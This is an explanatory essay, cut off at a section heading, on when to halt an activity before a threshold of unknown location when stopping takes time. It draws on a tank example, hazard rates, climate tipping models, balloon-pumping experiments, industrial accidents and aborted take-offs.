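# When to stop before a danger whose location is unknown: uncertain thresholds, slow brakes and margins of error

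## The problem: an unknown danger point and a stop that takes time

Many activities bring more benefit the further people take them, until they pass a point that sets off serious harm. Examples include filling a reservoir, burning fossil fuels, and letting infections rise during an epidemic so that businesses can stay open. Often nobody knows in advance where that point is, and often the activity continues for a while after someone orders it to stop. Whoever is in charge has to decide when to give the order without knowing how much further the activity can safely go.

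Economists have worked on versions of this problem for half a century. In *Catastrophes, delays, and learning* (2026), Liski and Salanié find the formal approach already in a 1976 study by Kemp on how to eat a cake of unknown size. Tsur and Zemel applied it to natural catastrophes in the 1990s, and later authors applied it to climate and shared resources. Engineers face the same problem with valves, brakes and dams. It has also entered the debate on artificial intelligence, where the capability of AI systems can be treated like the water in the reservoir. In the model of *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a useful pause has to begin before the risk first exceeds its ceiling.

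### The tank

In a simple example, an operator is filling a 100-centimetre-high tank with water, and each centimetre of water is worth the same amount of money. The tank wall has a weak horizontal seam that splits once the water rises above it. The operator knows that the seam exists but not its height, which could be anything from 0 to 100 centimetres. With the valve fully open, the water rises 2 centimetres a minute. The valve takes ten minutes to close, and the flow falls at a steady rate during that time, so the water rises another 10 centimetres after the operator begins to close it.

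| Term | Meaning | In the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Level, x | How far the activity has gone | Height of the water |
| Threshold, S | The level beyond which the activity sets off serious harm | Height of the seam |
| Halt | An ordered stop to further increases in the level, which whoever ordered it may later lift | Closing the valve |
| Command point, c | The level at which someone gives the order to halt | 60 cm, say |
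| Lag, L | The time between the order and the moment the level stops rising | 10 minutes |
| Overrun, d | The further rise in the level during the lag | 10 cm |
| Margin, m | The distance deliberately kept between the command point and the best estimate of the threshold | 20 cm, if the best estimate is 80 |

A halt stops the water from rising but does not lower it. That would require draining the tank, and in many real cases there is no drain. The water stops at c + d, above the command point c, so an operator who orders a halt at 60 centimetres ends up with 70. The overrun d depends on the water's speed as well as the lag. If the water had been rising at 4 centimetres a minute, the same valve would have let in 20 centimetres after the order.

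The margin needs more care because the best estimate of the threshold changes as the water rises. Before filling starts, the middle of the range of possible heights is 50. Once the water has reached 60 and the seam has held, only heights from 60 to 100 remain possible, and the middle of that range is 80. Each centimetre the water rises safely raises the estimate by half a centimetre, so the margin shrinks by half a centimetre. The word "deliberately" also matters. If an operator stops at 60 because the shift is over and the seam later turns out to be at 90, there was room to spare, but it doesn't count as a margin because the operator didn't leave it on purpose.

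### Putting a chance on the next centimetre

The seam has a fixed height, so the probabilities describe the operator's knowledge, not randomness in the steel. F(x) is the probability that the seam lies at height x or lower. If every height from 0 to 100 centimetres is equally likely, F(60) is 0.6. The density f(x) is the probability per centimetre around height x, which in this case is 0.01 throughout the range.

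Neither quantity gives the operator what the decision calls for. With the water at 60 and the seam intact, the possibility that the seam lay at 30 has dropped out. What matters is the chance that it lies just ahead, given that it does not lie behind. That is the hazard rate:

h(x) = f(x) / (1 − F(x))

The denominator is the probability that the seam lies above x. Dividing by it rescales the probabilities of the remaining heights so that they add up to 1. At 60 centimetres, the chance that the seam lies in the next centimetre is 0.01 / 0.4 = 0.025, or 1 in 40. Counting gives the same answer, because the water has ruled out sixty of the hundred equally likely centimetres and the seam is in one of the remaining forty. At the bottom of the tank the chance was only 1 in 100. With this distribution, the next step becomes more dangerous the longer the water rises safely.

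The formula comes from the study of how products wear out. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook from the US standards institute, describes the hazard rate as the rate at which the survivors in a population are "falling over the cliff" at a given instant. Reliability engineers measure it against time, but here the level replaces time. Multiplying the rate by the length of a small interval gives roughly the chance of failure within it, according to NTNU's *Failure rate function*, a Norwegian university's teaching page. For larger steps, the operator has to use F instead.

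A maker of fuel pumps can estimate F by testing a thousand pumps and counting the failures. But there is only one tank, just as there is only one Greenland ice sheet, so F has to come from physical reasoning, models and judgement. Liski and Salanié therefore treat F as the planner's prior belief, held before any of the levels has been tried.

Whether a good record should reassure anyone depends on where they expected the danger to be. Suppose the operator thinks the seam is probably a flaw near the base. They put a 90% chance on the lowest 20 centimetres and spread the other 10% evenly over the rest. The hazard rate is then about 1 in 12 at 10 centimetres. Just past 20 it drops to 1 in 80, because the water has passed the most likely stretch, and then it climbs again. Liski and Salanié assume a hazard rate that never falls as the level rises, which fits an evenly spread belief but excludes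 this one.

The hazard rate in the tank is a chance per centimetre, not per minute. An operator who closes the valve and lets the water stand at 70 for a year runs no further risk from the seam, provided that a split would have shown itself at once. Lowering the water to 50 and refilling to 70 is just as safe, and neither course gives the operator any new information about where the seam would split. *A class of singular control problems with tipping points* (2025) has the same feature, but with the danger below. A decision maker draws down a reserve and learns nothing more about the tipping point's location until the reserve reaches a new low. In other models, a catastrophe can arrive at any moment, with a probability that depends on the current level, so even standing still is dangerous. Liski and Salanié point out that this amounts to assuming that the harm is already on its way, whereas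 in the simple threshold model everyone has certainly avoided it so far.

### Four things the operator may not know

In the tank as described, only the height of the seam is unknown. Real operators may also misread the current level, misjudge how quickly they can stop, or fail to notice that they have passed the seam. These problems need different remedies, though people often group them all as "uncertainty". For example, a better gauge helps an operator read the level but not find the seam.

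Ice-sheet modellers broadly agree that enough sustained warming would melt nearly all of the Greenland ice sheet over thousands of years, but they disagree about how much warming that would take. *Hysteresis of the Greenland ice sheet* (Gutiérrez-González, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) places the threshold between 1.5 and 2 degrees of global warming above pre-industrial temperatures. *A topographically controlled tipping point for complete Greenland ice sheet melt* (Petrini, Scherrenberg and colleagues, 2025), which used a different model, places it at 3.4 degrees. In that study's simulations, raising the warming from 3.2 to 3.4 degrees changed the outcome from an ice sheet with half its mass to almost no ice sheet. The two studies' estimates differ by several times that 0.2-degree step.

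Staff at the Buncefield oil depot in southern England knew that Tank 912 held 6 million litres, but in the early hours of 11 December 2005 they did not know how much petrol was in it. According to *Buncefield*, the account by the regulators (the Competent Authority), the tank's gauge stuck at 03:05 and went on showing a constant level while the tank filled. The gauge had stuck fourteen times since the end of August. The tank's alarms could not sound because they depended on the same reading, and a separate switch meant to shut off the flow was inoperable because it lacked a padlock whose purpose nobody on site understood. Petrol began to spill from the roof vents by 05:37, and the vapour exploded just after 06:01.

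On 21 October 2024, a train driver approaching the passing loop at Talerddig, in Wales, was braking for a defined stopping place. The train ran about 1,080 metres past it and hit an oncoming train, and a passenger died. In *Collision between two passenger trains near Talerddig, Powys* (2026), Britain's rail accident investigators, RAIB, attribute the overrun to slippery rails, an approach speed too high for the available grip, and sanding equipment that put no sand on the track. Beyond the loop, the line ran steeply downhill and was even more slippery, and the train did not slow at all there with its brakes on. RAIB identifies a possible underlying factor in the safety model behind the signalling, which assumed a predictable braking rate whatever the state of the rails, while the system's design allowed smaller safety margins.

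The builders of Teton Dam in Idaho, which failed in 1976 during its first filling, did not see at once that they had crossed the danger point. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that nobody watched the dam around the clock at that critical stage. Staff discovered the erosion from the leak only when they arrived for work, about five hours before the collapse. Readings that could have given the designers a clue were sent by routine delivery and reached them the day after. *The Teton Basin Project*, a history by the Bureau of Reclamation, which built the dam, puts the deaths at eleven.

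In slower systems, the gap between crossing the threshold and the resulting harm can last far longer than five hours. Liski and Salanié compare this to skating out over thinning ice. The first crack sets off the danger, the break comes later, and the skater may still turn back in between. In their model, the planner sees only the break, not the crack. They note that Greenland may already have passed its threshold, perhaps as long ago as the 1970s, without anyone being able to tell. The legacy is the probability that past steps have already set off such a hidden harm, and it is discussed later with damage after the threshold.

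Actual accidents combine these unknowns. At Teton the crews could not immediately open the main river outlet because a contractor was behind schedule, so they had a brake problem as well as a detection problem. *Teton Dam (Idaho, 1976)*, a page of lessons for dam engineers, therefore says that every dam needs a working means of lowering its reservoir. At Buncefield the supervisors had lost track of both the fuel level and the likely overrun. They did not know that the flow into the depot had risen from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour shortly before the explosion. Each minute at full flow brought in 15 cubic metres, when they would have expected about 9. The emergency stop button on their screen had never been connected, and even a working one might have needed several minutes to close the valves.

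### Stopping too early and stopping too late

An operator who does not know where the seam is can stop too early or too late. Suppose the operator orders a halt at 60 centimetres and the water comes to rest at 70. If the seam is at 90, this is an early error, a halt when more could safely have been gained, and the operator gives up 20 centimetres of useful water. If the seam is at 65, the same order is a late error, because the water crosses the threshold before it stops rising, even though the seam was still intact when the operator gave the order.

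The losses from stopping too early and too late grow differently. Each centimetre by which the filling stops too early loses one centimetre of water, so a small early error does little harm. Stopping too late loses the whole tank, whether the water passes the seam by a millimetre or by half a metre. Not every threshold is this abrupt. A skater who breaks through close to shore is better off than one who breaks through far out, and people can sometimes undo a crossing by bringing the level back down in time. But some late errors are close to permanent. Gutiérrez-González and colleagues found that once the Greenland ice has retreated, cooling back to the original temperature does not restore the original ice sheet. An early error usually leaves the choice open, since whoever ordered the halt can lift it, but the benefits lost in the meantime do not come back and may be large, as when a needless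 lockdown deprives people of their livelihoods.

Stopping too late also leaves clearer evidence than stopping too early. A burst tank usually leads to an inquiry, but a tank that somebody stopped filling too soon just has some water in it, as it would if they had stopped at the right moment. Similarly, a government that locks down and sees its hospitals cope does not find out whether they would have coped without the lockdown. The details of Buncefield, Talerddig and Teton are on record because public bodies investigated them, and no public body investigates a tank that was stopped too soon. Anyone who learns only from recorded failures will therefore see the harm of stopping late far more clearly than the harm of stopping early.

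That is a reason to estimate the forgone benefit explicitly rather than assume it is small. The best stopping level depends on the benefit lost by stopping too early, the harm done by stopping too late, and the hazard rate that connects the two. Some advocates of the precautionary principle would give priority to avoiding the late error even where nobody can credibly estimate its probability, which is a different rule and needs its own defence.

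## Where to stop when the threshold is unknown

Suppose for now that the valve on the tank shuts the instant the operator touches it, and that a split seam shows at once. There is then no overrun to allow for and no hidden damage, and the height of the seam is the only unknown. At every centimetre the operator can stop or let in one more. One more centimetre brings a small gain and a small chance of a large loss, so the operator should go on as long as

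gain from the next step > h(x) × loss from crossing

and stop when the two sides are equal. Here h(x) is the hazard rate, the chance of meeting the seam in the next centimetre.

In the tank, a split seam loses all the water. Suppose it also floods the building, which costs as much as K centimetres of water are worth. At level x the loss from crossing is then x + K. If every height from 0 to 100 is equally likely, the hazard rate is 1/(100 − x), and the operator goes on while

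1 > (x + K) / (100 − x)

This holds for every x below 50 − K/2.

Looking at the whole plan instead of the next step gives the same level. An operator who plans to stop at x ends up with x centimetres if the seam is higher, which has a probability of (100 − x)/100. If the seam is lower, which has a probability of x/100, the operator has no water and a bill of K. The expected value of the plan is

V(x) = x(100 − x)/100 − Kx/100

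The slope of this curve is (100 − 2x − K)/100, which falls to zero at x = 50 − K/2. With no flood damage (K = 0), the operator should stop at 50. With K = 60, the best level is 20. With K = 100, the operator should not start, because even the first centimetre carries a 1 in 100 chance of losing 100 and can gain only 1.

An operator who follows this rule still takes a lot of risk. With K = 0 the tank bursts half the time, and the plan is worth 25 centimetres on average. With K = 60 it bursts one time in five, and the plan is worth only 4 centimetres.

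Small mistakes in choosing the level lower the expected value only slightly. Missing the best level by e centimetres lowers the expected value by e²/100, so an operator who is 10 centimetres off loses 1 centimetre on average, and one who is 30 off loses 9. Stopping too late does far more harm than stopping too early, but the best level already allows for that. Close to that level, going slightly too far and stopping slightly too soon lead to the same average loss.

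The best level also depends on what is lost if the threshold is crossed. If the operator sells each centimetre of water as it arrives, a burst tank costs only the flood damage, and the best level rises to 100 − K. With K = 60, that is 40 instead of 20. Liski and Salanié's version of the rule, for a planner who looks many years ahead, leaves out past benefits because a catastrophe cannot undo them. The gain is the immediate benefit of a slightly faster rise plus the discounted effect of living with a higher level from then on. The loss is the value of holding the present level for ever minus the value of what remains after the catastrophe.

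### Why a good record does not raise the target

If the operator with K = 0 has reached 50 centimetres with the seam intact, going on to 60 is worse on average than stopping, even though the middle of the remaining range has risen from 50 to 75. Going on would leave 60 centimetres with a probability of 40/50 and nothing otherwise, which is worth 48 on average, less than the 50 the operator already has.

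The same holds at any level. For an operator who has safely reached x, a plan to stop at some higher level y has an expected value of

[y(100 − y) − K(y − x)] / (100 − x)

Whatever x is, this is largest at y = 50 − K/2, or at x itself if the water has already passed that level. This is because a plan to stop at 50 takes effect only if the seam lies above 50, since otherwise the tank would burst before the water got there. When the water reaches 50, the operator learns only that the seam is higher, which the plan already accounted for.

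*Uncertainty and Irreversibility in Groundwater Resource Management* (Tsur and Zemel, 1994) credits this observation to Long, who made it in 1975 about resource owners who feared nationalisation. It applies only when the sole new information is that nothing has happened so far. Other information, such as a scan of the steel or a creak from the wall, can move the target up or down. The argument still holds when F itself is in doubt. An operator torn between two theories of where the seam lies can weight them by plausibility and combine them into a single F, and the plan based on that F also assumes survival.

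### Levels best left unchanged

In Kemp's problem of the cake of unknown size, the danger is running out, and every bite brings it closer. The eater's only safe option is not to eat at all. In Tsur and Zemel's groundwater problem, rain refills the aquifer, so some use is safe. If the water table falls below some unknown level, salt water enters and permanently ruins the source. A manager who pumps out exactly as much as flows in keeps the water table where it is and runs no risk. The manager must decide whether to pump more than that.

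If the manager knows the danger level, there is a single best level for the water table, and the manager should move to it from any starting point. Tsur and Zemel showed that when the danger level is unknown, there can be a range of levels at which the manager should hold the water table steady. A manager who starts above the range should draw the water down to the upper edge, and one who starts below it should let the aquifer refill to the lower edge. Within the range, drawing the water down further would be profitable if the salt water were certain to be out of reach, but the chance of losing all future income from the aquifer outweighs the gain. Letting the water rise would not make the aquifer any safer, because the present level has already proved safe.

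The tank has such a range too. Suppose K = 60 and the previous shift has filled the tank to 70 centimetres without splitting the seam. The new operator would never have gone beyond 20. But draining the tank to 20 would waste 50 centimetres of water without reducing any risk, so the operator should leave it at 70. Two operators with the same beliefs and stakes can therefore be right to hold different levels, depending on where they started. Being above the best stopping level for someone starting from zero is not by itself a reason to go back.

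The range to leave alone can be wide. Tsur and Zemel's worked example assumes a constant hazard rate and a discount rate equal to the aquifer's refill rate. A manager who knew that the salt water was out of reach would draw the water down to a certain level. Under uncertainty, the manager stops a little less than 60% of the way down to that level, and the range to leave alone covers the rest. Tsur and Zemel found a similar range for atmospheric pollution in *Accounting for global warming risks* (1996).

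All this depends on the harm showing immediately. If an earlier step may have set off damage that nobody can see yet, going back may be worthwhile.

### The rule in a climate model

*Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2012) adds an unknown threshold to DICE, William Nordhaus's widely used model of the world economy and the climate. The policymaker in the model in effect sets a carbon tax, and the threshold is a level of global warming. It is equally likely to be at any temperature between the highest reached so far and an upper limit of 4.27 degrees above the 1900 level, so its expected value in 2005 was 2.5 degrees. As in the tank, the hazard rate rises as warming continues without crossing the threshold. In 2005, another tenth of a degree had about a 1 in 35 chance of crossing it, and the chance would be about 1 in 18 once warming had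 safely reached 2.5 degrees.

Lemoine and Traeger modeled two kinds of tipping. In the first, the climate becomes more sensitive, so that a doubling of carbon dioxide eventually causes 4, 5 or 6 degrees of warming instead of 3. In the second, land and oceans remove 25%, 50% or 75% less carbon dioxide from the air.

| | Best carbon tax in 2015, per tonne of CO2 | Peak warming |
|---|---|---|
| No tipping | about $10 | 3.3 °C |
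| Strongest rise in sensitivity | $13.50 | 2.8 °C |
| Strongest weakening of carbon removal | $14 | 3.0 °C |

The dollar amounts reflect an early version of DICE, so the increase of about 40% is more informative than the amounts. *Watch Your Step* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2014), the published version of the study, emphasises that the possibility of tipping raises the best tax by more as time goes on. Most of the increase comes from the second half of the stopping rule, the effect of today's emissions on the chance of crossing the threshold, now or later.

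As in the tank, the best policy leaves a large risk of crossing the threshold. If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere up to 4.27 degrees, a path that peaks at 2.8 degrees has a nearly 60% chance of crossing it, compared with more than 70% for the path chosen without considering tipping. The policymaker accepts this risk because, in the model, the losses from tipping do not justify the cost of avoiding it altogether. If tipping would be much worse than the model assumes, the best peak should be lower, just as a higher K lowers the best level in the tank. Lemoine and Traeger expect a stronger effect on policy if there are several possible tipping points at once.

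In a version of Lemoine and Traeger's model where temperature responds to emissions without delay, the best policy holds the temperature for most of a century at the highest level known to be safe. Wiskich (2019), in *The optimal carbon tax with a tipping climate and peak temperature*, also finds a long stay at the peak. Once the temperature stops reaching new highs, an extra tonne of carbon dioxide no longer risks tipping, which removes one of the reasons for the tax. Wiskich finds that the tax also falls when the planner learns that tipping has not occurred. This is consistent with the point about good records, because a planner can work out in advance what the tax will be if no tipping happens. When Lemoine and Traeger include the delay in warming, the long plateau disappears because the policymaker can no longer control the temperature precisely.

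### When the level moves by itself

In the models so far, the decision maker fully controls the level. *A class of singular control problems with tipping points* models a reserve that also rises and falls at random, as a fish stock does with the weather. A random drop alone can push the reserve to a new low and past the tipping point, so the manager needs a safety margin.

*A class of singular control problems with tipping points* finds three possible best policies for a manager whose reserve stands at its record low. One is to let the reserve grow to a certain height and harvest only what rises above it. That height depends on the record low, because a manager whose reserve has survived a very low level knows that more of the range is safe and can keep a smaller cushion. Another policy is to take a large amount at once, and only then begin to build the cushion.

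In the remaining cases, no best policy exists. The manager would like to take a large amount at once, but only if this does not cross the tipping point, whose location is unknown. Taking the amount gradually lets the manager change course as soon as the system tips, but any delay reduces the benefit. The manager can therefore always do slightly better by going slightly faster, but taking everything at once would remove the chance to react.

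### How beliefs about the threshold change the answer

So far we have assumed that the seam is equally likely to lie at any height. The table shows the best stopping level for other beliefs about the seam's height when the tank starts empty.

| Where the operator thinks the seam is | Best level, K = 0 | Best level, K = 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere from 0 to 100 | 50 | 20 |
| Anywhere from 20 to 80 | 40 | 20 |
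| Anywhere from 40 to 60 | 40 | 40 |
| 60% chance in the lowest 20, otherwise anywhere above | 50 | do not start |
| 50% chance that there is no seam, otherwise anywhere | 100 | 70 |

The first three beliefs all have their midpoint at 50, but they lead to different decisions. An operator who is sure that the seam lies between 40 and 60 should stop at 40, which carries no risk, because each further centimetre is too dangerous. With the widest range, no level above zero is completely safe, so the operator has to take some risk to get any water. Pannell Discussions' *Ecological thresholds, uncertainty and decision making* makes the general point that a threshold's effect on a manager's decisions can depend greatly on how uncertain its location is.

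More uncertainty calls for more caution only if it adds danger to the levels that the decision maker is considering. With K = 60, widening the range from 40–60 to 0–100 lowers the best level from 40 to 20. In Lemoine and Traeger's model, raising the upper limit of the range calls for less caution, because it shifts probability towards temperatures that the policymaker would never reach. As the limit rises towards 9 degrees, the best policy approaches the one for a world without tipping. With a limit of 3 degrees, the best tax for 2015 rises as high as $16.50 and warming peaks just above 2.5 degrees.

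The fourth belief in the table shows how looking only one step ahead can go wrong. With K = 0, the operator who checks each centimetre in turn stops at about 17, where the hazard rate is 6% and the loss is 17 centimetres. That plan is worth about 8 centimetres on average. But the hazard rate drops sharply above 20, and continuing through the dangerous stretch to stop at 50 is worth 12.5. This mistake can't happen in the tank if the hazard rate never falls, as Liski and Salanié assume. Otherwise, the operator has to compare whole plans. If the chance of a flaw in the lowest 20 centimetres is 90% instead of 60%, stopping at about 11 is better than continuing through the dangerous stretch.

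These answers are only as good as the operator's beliefs about where the threshold is. Minimax regret, a rule that uses no probabilities, also happens to give 50 − K/2 for the basic tank, but the two rules can give different answers when the operator has reason to think some heights are more likely than others.

### How people do: balloons and bombs

Psychologists have been running a version of the tank experiment for more than twenty years. Lejuez, Read, Kahler and colleagues (2002) introduced the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, in which people inflate a balloon on a computer screen, in *Evaluation of a behavioral measure of risk taking*. According to *Balloon Analog Risk Task (BART)*, a guide from the business school UBC Sauder, there are 90 balloons and each successful pump earns 5 cents. Players can cash out at any time, but if the balloon pops first, they lose what they earned on it.

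In the usual version, the computer picks the bursting pump at random from 1 to 128, with each equally likely. *Relationship of the balloon analog risk task to neurocognitive impairment* gives the chance that the balloon bursts on pump i, if it has survived until then, as 1/(128 − i + 1). This is the tank's hazard rate with K = 0, so the best plan is to stop halfway, at 64 pumps. The chance of a burst rises slowly at first and is still only 1 in 65 at the 64th pump. *Risky decision-making is associated with residential choice in healthy older adults* also gives 64 as the best number, but wrongly describes the chance as rising linearly from 1/128 to 1. If it did, the best plan would be to stop after 11 pumps.

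Young adults typically pump about half the best number of times, according to the same study, which cites Lejuez and colleagues. Stopping at 32 pumps earns $1.20 per balloon on average, compared with $1.60 for stopping at 64, so these players give up a quarter of what they could expect to earn.

They might stop this early simply because they dislike risk. Economists often describe risk aversion by assuming that a person values an amount of money m at m^r, where r = 1 means indifference to risk and smaller values mean more aversion. A player who knows the odds should then stop at a fraction r/(1 + r) of the range, so stopping at 32 out of 128 implies r = 1/3. Someone that cautious would choose a certain $1 over an even chance of $7 or nothing, which is hard to believe of people playing for small sums.

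A similar experiment with known odds also suggests that risk aversion explains a small part of what happens with the balloons. In *The “bomb” risk elicitation task*, Crosetto and Filippin (2013) had people choose how many of 100 boxes to collect when one of them contained a bomb. Earnings rose with each box, and a player who collected the bomb got nothing. This is the tank with K = 0, and the best number is 50. In their slides, *The Bomb Risk Elicitation Task*, they report an average of 46.5 boxes, which they translate into an r of about 0.85. Just over half the players stopped before 50, but about a third went beyond it. On average, then, people who knew the odds stopped only a little early. The comparison with the balloons is rough because the two experiments differ in their players and procedures.

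Ignorance of the odds probably explains more of the early stopping. *DAT1 Polymorphism Is Associated with Risk Taking* describes a version in which players are told only that each balloon will burst at some point between the first pump and the moment it fills the screen. A player who guesses that the limit is 64 pumps would be right to stop at 32 if the guess were correct. But the player can learn that it is wrong by counting bursts. With a limit of 64, half the balloons would burst by the 32nd pump. Only a quarter do, so a player who stops at 32 on each of 30 balloons should see seven or eight bursts instead of fifteen. Stopping early on the first few balloons is therefore a reasonable response to not knowing the odds, but still stopping at 32 on the last few looks more like an error.

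There is some evidence that players do learn. *Beyond risk reduction* cites earlier studies, including the original one, in which performance improved in later trials. In *Risk‐Taking Facilitates Implicit Learning in Young Adults*, people who pumped more in the first third of the task earned more points overall, with a correlation of 0.71, and balloons burst 23% less often in the last third than in the first. The paper concludes that taking risks early helps people learn, but the correlation alone is weak evidence for that. Most people pump too little, so anyone who generally pumps more will earn more even without learning. The total also includes the points from the first third.

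The measurements may also exaggerate how early people stop. When a balloon bursts, nobody sees how far the player meant to go, so researchers usually average the pumps on only the balloons that survive. Suppose a player aims for 32 pumps on half the balloons and 96 on the other half. The average aim is 64, but most of the balloons with the higher aim burst, so the average for the surviving balloons is only 48. The bomb task avoids this problem by recording every player's choice, even when the player collects the bomb.

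Lejuez and colleagues found that people who took more risk with the balloons also scored higher on impulsivity and reported more risky behaviour in their own lives, including behaviour that endangered their health and safety. But a player who misjudges the balloons loses a few dollars at most and gets dozens of chances to correct the mistake, whereas the operator of the tank has to estimate the seam's strength without having seen a similar tank burst.

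## What a slow brake changes

The valve in the previous section closed instantly. Suppose instead that another 15 centimetres of water run in after the operator begins to close it. If the seam is equally likely to lie at any height and a burst loses only the water (K = 0), the best final water level is still 50 centimetres, so the operator should begin closing the valve at 35.

The target stays at 50 because both the gain and the risk depend on where the water ends up. If the operator gives the order at c and the overrun is d, the water stops at c + d, and the plan's expected value is V(c + d). If the operator waits until the gauge shows 50, the water ends up at 65, and the plan is worth 22.75 centimetres on average instead of 25. The loss is small only because the seam could be anywhere, and the same mistake would burst the tank if the seam lay at exactly 50.

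A faster valve lets the operator decide later, but it does not raise the target either. If the overrun fell from 15 centimetres to 5, the operator could give the order at 45 centimetres instead of 35, and the water would still come to rest at 50. With the original valve, halving the flow would halve the overrun, so the operator could give the order at 42.5. The tank would take longer to fill, but the operator could avoid most of the delay by slowing the flow only near the command point.

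A slow enough brake can make an activity not worth starting. With K = 60, the target is 20, and stopping above 40 is worse on average than leaving the tank empty. If the overrun is 25, the operator's best option is to open the valve and begin closing it at once. If the overrun is more than 40, the valve should stay shut.

### When the level keeps doubling

The flow into the tank is steady, so the overrun is a fixed number of centimetres. When an activity grows by doubling, the overrun also depends on how far the activity has already gone. Suppose the level doubles every four months and the brake takes six months, with growth continuing at full speed until the end of the lag. The level then ends up 2^(6/4), or 2.8, times as high as it was when the order came. To end on target, the order has to come at 35% of the target. With a three-month brake the level rises only 1.7 times, and the order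 can wait until 59%. In general,

command point = target / 2^(L/D)

where L is the lag and D is the doubling time.

| Doubling time | Lag | Order at this share of the target |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 12 months | 12.5% |
| 4 months | 6 months | 35% |
| 4 months | 3 months | 59% |
| 8 months | 6 months | 59% |
| 3 months | 6 months | 25% |

Only the ratio of the lag to the doubling time matters, so making the brake twice as fast leaves the same room to continue as halving the growth rate.

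If the level doubles every four months, an order to stop at 35% of the target is on time, because the level will cover the remaining distance in the six months the brake takes to work. The order looks premature to anyone used to steady growth, because almost two thirds of the distance remains. Someone who expects that rate and gives the order at 35% ends up 41% above the target if the level actually doubles every three months. An order that comes a month late overshoots the target by 19% when the doubling time is four months, and by 9% when it is eight.

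For a law, the lag includes the months before it takes effect, which matters for proposals to pause AI development.

### When the overrun is uncertain

Suppose the operator knows that the seam is at 50 centimetres, but the valve is unreliable. The overrun will be either 5 or 25 centimetres, with equal probability, and K is still 0. An order at 25 leaves the water at 30 or 50, for an average value of 40. An order at 45 leaves it at 50 half the time and bursts the tank the other half, for an average value of 25. Any order between 25 and 45 is worse than one at 45, because the long overrun still bursts the tank and the short one leaves less water. The operator should therefore give the order at 25, as if the long overrun were certain. An order at 45 is better only if the probability of the long overrun is below 2 in 7, and flood damage would lower that threshold.

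If the seam could be anywhere from 0 to 100, the best command point is 35, which is 50 minus the average overrun. The water then comes to rest at 40 or 60, and each of those levels is worth 24 on average. An operator who planned for the long overrun and gave the order at 25 would average only 23.

The difference comes from how much is lost by missing the target in each direction. With the seam at exactly 50, going one centimetre too far loses everything, while stopping one centimetre short loses only that centimetre. When the seam is equally likely to be anywhere in the range, missing the target by 10 centimetres loses the same amount on average in either direction. From a command point of 35, giving the order a centimetre earlier would gain 0.2 centimetres on average if the overrun turned out long and lose 0.2 if it turned out short. These effects cancel, so there is no reason to change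 the command point.

| Where the seam is | Order if the overrun is 15 | Order if it is 5 or 25 | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly at 50 | 35 | 25 | falls from 50 to 40 |
| Anywhere from 40 to 60 | 25 | 15 | falls from 40 to 30 |
| Anywhere from 0 to 100 | 35 | 35 | falls from 25 to 24 |

A more predictable brake therefore helps most when people know the threshold well. A more predictable valve gains an operator 10 centimetres on average if they know where the seam is, but only 1 if they have little idea. Engineers often work with limits in known places, such as the end of a runway or a stop signal, and plan for a bad stop rather than an average one.

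### The last moment to abandon a take-off

A pilot who abandons a take-off needs enough runway to stop, and a faster aircraft needs more. For each take-off, the crew has a speed called V1. The *Pilot Guide to Takeoff Safety* from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, defines it as the highest speed at which the pilot can begin to stop and still come to rest on the runway. Pilots often call V1 the decision speed, but according to the guide this name is misleading, because a pilot who only starts to decide at V1 will start to brake later, at a higher speed.

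The calculation allows for some of the lag. It assumes that the engine failure or other event happens at least one second before V1, which gives the pilot time to recognise it. Test pilots then need a second or less to apply the brakes, cut the thrust and raise the speedbrakes on the wings, but they know that the stop is coming. In one common method, the manufacturer therefore adds the distance that the aircraft covers in two seconds without braking. This typically makes the stopping distance 400 to 600 feet longer than in the tests. The FAA stresses that this allowance is for carrying out the stop and gives no extra time to decide on it.

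The allowance covers only a short delay, because near V1 a heavy jet travels 200 to 300 feet a second and gains another 3 to 6 knots every second. A delay of a second or two uses several hundred feet of runway.

V1 is also the lowest speed at which an aircraft can lose an engine and still take off safely, clearing the end of the runway by 35 feet. Pilots past the command point can therefore take off instead of stopping, an option the tank operator lacks. The guide recommends continuing the takeoff after V1 unless the pilot has reason to think that the aircraft is unsafe or unable to fly.

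By the end of 2003, Western-built jets had made about 430 million take-offs, and crews had abandoned an estimated 143,000 of them. In 97 of these cases the aircraft ran off the runway in an accident or serious incident, and more than 400 people died. *Takeoff Safety*, a set of training slides from ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, reports that crews began 55% of the 97 stops above V1, 25% at or below V1, and 21% at an unknown speed. Of the stops with a known speed, about seven in ten began too late.

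In one of them, the copilot's side window opened at 154 knots, four knots above V1. The crew tried to stop, and the aircraft ran into a blast fence, tore open its left wing and caught fire. According to the FAA, the aircraft could have continued the take-off in about 52% of the 97 cases and still had full power in more than three quarters of them. When something goes wrong after V1, stopping is often more dangerous than continuing, even though it may seem more cautious.

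These percentages describe only overruns. They don't measure how likely an overrun is, because the record omits crews that stop from above V1 and stay on the runway. Masson quotes such a case, from London Gatwick in June 2024, in *Any rejected takeoff from above V1 is a potential overrun*. When the first officer heard the automated V1 call, he or she pulled the thrust levers back instead of moving a hand to the control column, and could not explain why afterwards. The aircraft stopped with about 700 metres of runway left and a fire in its brakes.

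*Rejecting a Takeoff After V1…Why Does It (Still) Happen?* (Van Es, 2010) examined 135 accidents and serious incidents from 1980 to 2008 in which the crew began to stop above V1. In 90% of them the aircraft could not stop on the runway, though this sample too leaves out stops that ended well. In 17% of the cases up to 1993 and 11% of the later ones, the crew decided in time, before V1, but acted after it.

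Simulator tests help to explain such delays. In a 1970 Qantas test, an engine failed without warning just before V1. After the first call that something was wrong, the pilot took more than two seconds to react in 35% of cases and more than four in 17%. In a later study by Harris and Khan, pilots reacted faster as the aircraft's speed rose, but slower again as it approached V1. Van Es calculates that three seconds of assessing and deciding adds 9 to 18 knots to the aircraft's speed.

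The rate of these accidents fell by about 25% after the industry introduced a training programme in 1993 to reduce them, but van Es points out that better engines, tires and warning systems may account for some of the drop. Among stops begun above V1, the share that was wrong in hindsight fell only from 51% to 44%. Good training may shorten the time people take to react, but a plan that relies on an instant reaction at the last moment will sometimes fail.

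### Trains that brake for the driver

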